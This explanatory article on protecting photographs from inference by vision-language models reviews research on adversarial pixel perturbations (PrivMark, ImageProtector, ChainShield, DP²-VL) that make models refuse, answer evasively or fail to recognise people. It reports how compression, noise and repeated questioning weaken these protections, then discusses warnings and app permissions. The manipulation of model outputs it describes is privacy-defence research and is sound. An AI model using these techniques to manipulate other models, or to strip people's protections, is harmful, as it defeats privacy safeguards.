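| Commercial model | Random noise | ImageProtector | PrivMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 29.5–34.0% | 20.3–26.1% |
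| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 1.9–4.1% | 5.7–6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 29.6–30.3% | 24.0–35.0% |

Random noise of the same maximum strength achieved much of PrivMark's effect on GPT-4o and Claude, and nothing had much effect on Gemini. PrivMark allows changes of up to 26 levels, more than four times the limit in *Who Can See Through You?*, but Xing and colleagues describe the result as visually subtle. All three commercial models are from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

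Social networks often compress pictures, which can destroy small pixel changes. Xing and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5. Without compression, PrivMark cut trait words by 59.8 percent, and the model refused 72.7 percent of direct questions. Those figures fell to 50.5 and 44.8 percent after light JPEG compression (quality 90), and to 29.4 and 23.7 percent after heavy compression (quality 50). Shrinking the picture by a tenth made little difference.

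Xing and colleagues regard heavy compression as a deliberate attack because it visibly damages the picture. But a stranger who only wants to analyse a copy has no reason to care how it looks. Someone who knows the method could also search for pixel changes that cancel the protection, which the researchers call an open problem. They warn that presenting PrivMark to users as a privacy guarantee "would claim more than we measure".

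### Refusing every question

*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a blunter program, ImageProtector, which is meant to make a model refuse any question about a picture, private or not, with changes of up to 8 levels. If the photo owner doesn't know what strangers will ask, the program can prepare the picture against 50 general questions. Six open models then refused an average of 86 percent of questions about the pictures, compared with 95 percent when the owner knew the exact question in advance.

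This protection also makes models much less able to answer ordinary questions about the picture. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 92 percent of such questions about the original pictures, but only 3 or 4 percent about the protected ones. A blind person who asked a model to describe a friend's protected holiday picture would probably get a refusal. When a protected picture was part of the conversation, models even refused most general-knowledge questions unrelated to it.

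ImageProtector is also slow. Protecting one picture against general questions to LLaVA-1.5 took about 46 minutes on a graphics processor, or 10 minutes against one exact question. At the slower rate, a single processor would take about a month to protect 1,000 photographs. GPT4-V took only five minutes to guess every trait in the VIP dataset. Protection currently takes far more computing time than guessing, though the software could no doubt become faster.

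Protection can also weaken or disappear. Repeating a question several times in one conversation lowered the refusal rate with general preparation from 88 to about 70 percent. Slight random noise reduced refusals from over 90 percent to almost none, but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92 to about 80 percent. Shao and colleagues treat this loss of accuracy as a serious drawback for the person analysing the pictures. I doubt it would deter a data broker, who can tolerate a somewhat less accurate model if it answers questions about nearly every picture.

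In *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025) steer models towards harmless alternative answers instead of refusals, which avoids alerting a stranger that the picture is protected. However, if a wrong alternative ends up in a profile, the photo owner would have helped to create a false record about themselves.

### Photographs used for training

Perturbations can also protect against someone who trains a model on a person's photographs. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat in which an attacker collects someone's pictures and adds captions that name the person, their relatives or their possessions. The attacker then fine-tunes a VLM, giving an existing model further training on this material. Anyone who later shows the model a new picture of that person can get their name and the other facts, which come from the training captions rather than from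 inference about the new picture.

DP²-VL changes each picture by up to 8 levels so that the model encodes it very differently from an ordinary picture of the same person. The model then learns to connect the name with the altered pictures and fails to recognise the person in new, unaltered ones.

| Share of training pictures protected | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0% |
| Two in five | 83.6% |
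| Four in five | 50.7% |
| All | 2.1% |

The method works well only if nearly every picture is protected. Most people have years of unprotected pictures online, and friends and employers have posted more. Blurring or compressing the protected pictures before training also weakened the method, but even after heavy compression the model identified the person less than a third of the time.

### Warnings before sharing

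A warning changes neither the model nor the picture, but gives the photo's owner a chance to crop something out or not share it. It could particularly help blind people who don't know that a letter or a face is in the frame.

A useful warning system has to recognise private content reliably. Small models can run on the phone, which avoids uploading the whole album, but models like the three that mistook statues and dolls for people would probably raise many false alarms.

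The developer of a warning system would also need error rates for each kind of private content. In the study by Tsaprazlis and colleagues, people checked too few of the AI-made labels to estimate these rates.

Even a good detector could produce too many false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 photographs on a phone are sensitive, and a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. It would flag 45 of the sensitive photographs, along with 95 harmless ones. About two in three warnings would be false, and many people would probably start dismissing them without looking. The detector would also miss five sensitive photographs, which the owner might assume were safe because no warning appeared.

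Most detectors also look for things that disclose private information directly, such as bank cards, faces and medical records. They would flag a letter from a hospital but not the Packers logo in the dormitory. A VLM could instead list its guesses from a picture, but it could guess something from almost any picture, so the list would need to be short.

Unlike a stranger, people who see such guesses about themselves know which ones are right. Radway and colleagues suggest that phones let users preview what an app could infer before giving it access to their photos, ideally without sending any data off the phone. Participants became less willing to share their camera rolls after seeing Priva-See's guesses, which suggests that a preview could influence people's decisions. But some of the most revealing guesses were wrong, and someone who saw only those might conclude that the app couldn't learn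 much.

### Choosing which photographs an app receives

Limiting an app's access is the most dependable of these protections, because the app can't analyse photographs it doesn't have. iPhones have let users choose individual photographs for an app since iOS 14 in 2020, and Android has offered a similar choice since Android 14 in 2023. Both systems also have a photo picker, a screen run by the phone itself that gives the app only the picture the user selects.

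If Anna uses the picker to send her sister a picture of a birthday cake, the app never receives the screenshot of her bank balance. An app such as Priva-See, which prioritizes screenshots, would infer much less about her. With limited access, a company would also have fewer pictures to compare, making it harder to tell Anna's habits from one-off events.

The main drawback of limited access is inconvenience. Anna has to select pictures each time, and an app that backs up her whole album can't work without access to all of it. Many people will choose full access to stop the prompts. Limited access also doesn't help with the picture she does share, which still shows a box of metformin behind the cake. Withdrawing access later won't delete copies already on the company's servers. Her phone's settings also can't restrict the pictures of her on her sister's phone.

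Users learn little from the permission prompt about what an app might infer from their photos. Apple requires developers to give a reason for requesting access, but developers can choose to mention only the benefits. Android's prompt doesn't require a reason. Apple's and Google's app stores publish developers' statements about how their apps use data, but neither company can check what happens on a developer's own servers.

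Radway and colleagues recommend four changes:

- **Fuller explanations in permission prompts.** Every app should say why it wants access, and the prompt should also mention the privacy consequences. A request for location, for example, could warn that the app will probably be able to work out where the user lives and works.
- **Warnings about new data.** Phones should examine new photographs and other data locally, point out sensitive items such as a picture of a medical bill, and suggest ways to protect them, such as moving the picture to a hidden album.
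- **More detailed access records.** Apple's App Privacy Report shows when an app used the camera roll, but not which photographs it opened. A record of individual photographs would make misuse easier to spot.
- **Stricter rules for AI models.** Providers should explicitly forbid using their models to make invasive inferences about people.

The more detailed records seem particularly useful because they would show what an app did rather than what its developer promised. If a record showed that a photo editor had opened 300 screenshots the user never edited, the user would have good reason to delete the app or complain to a regulator. But the user would find out only after the app had read the screenshots, and the record wouldn't show what the company had inferred from them. An app with a legitimate reason to open every photograph, such as a backup service, would leave the same record whether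 or not it was building a profile.

Better prompts are easier to introduce, but people see many of them and often tap through without reading. Radway and colleagues also suggest asking separately for permission to read data and permission to infer sensitive traits from it. Anna could then let an app make a collage but not look for signs of illness. The phone could block the app's access to her photographs, but once the app had them, she would have to trust the company not to make the inferences she had refused.
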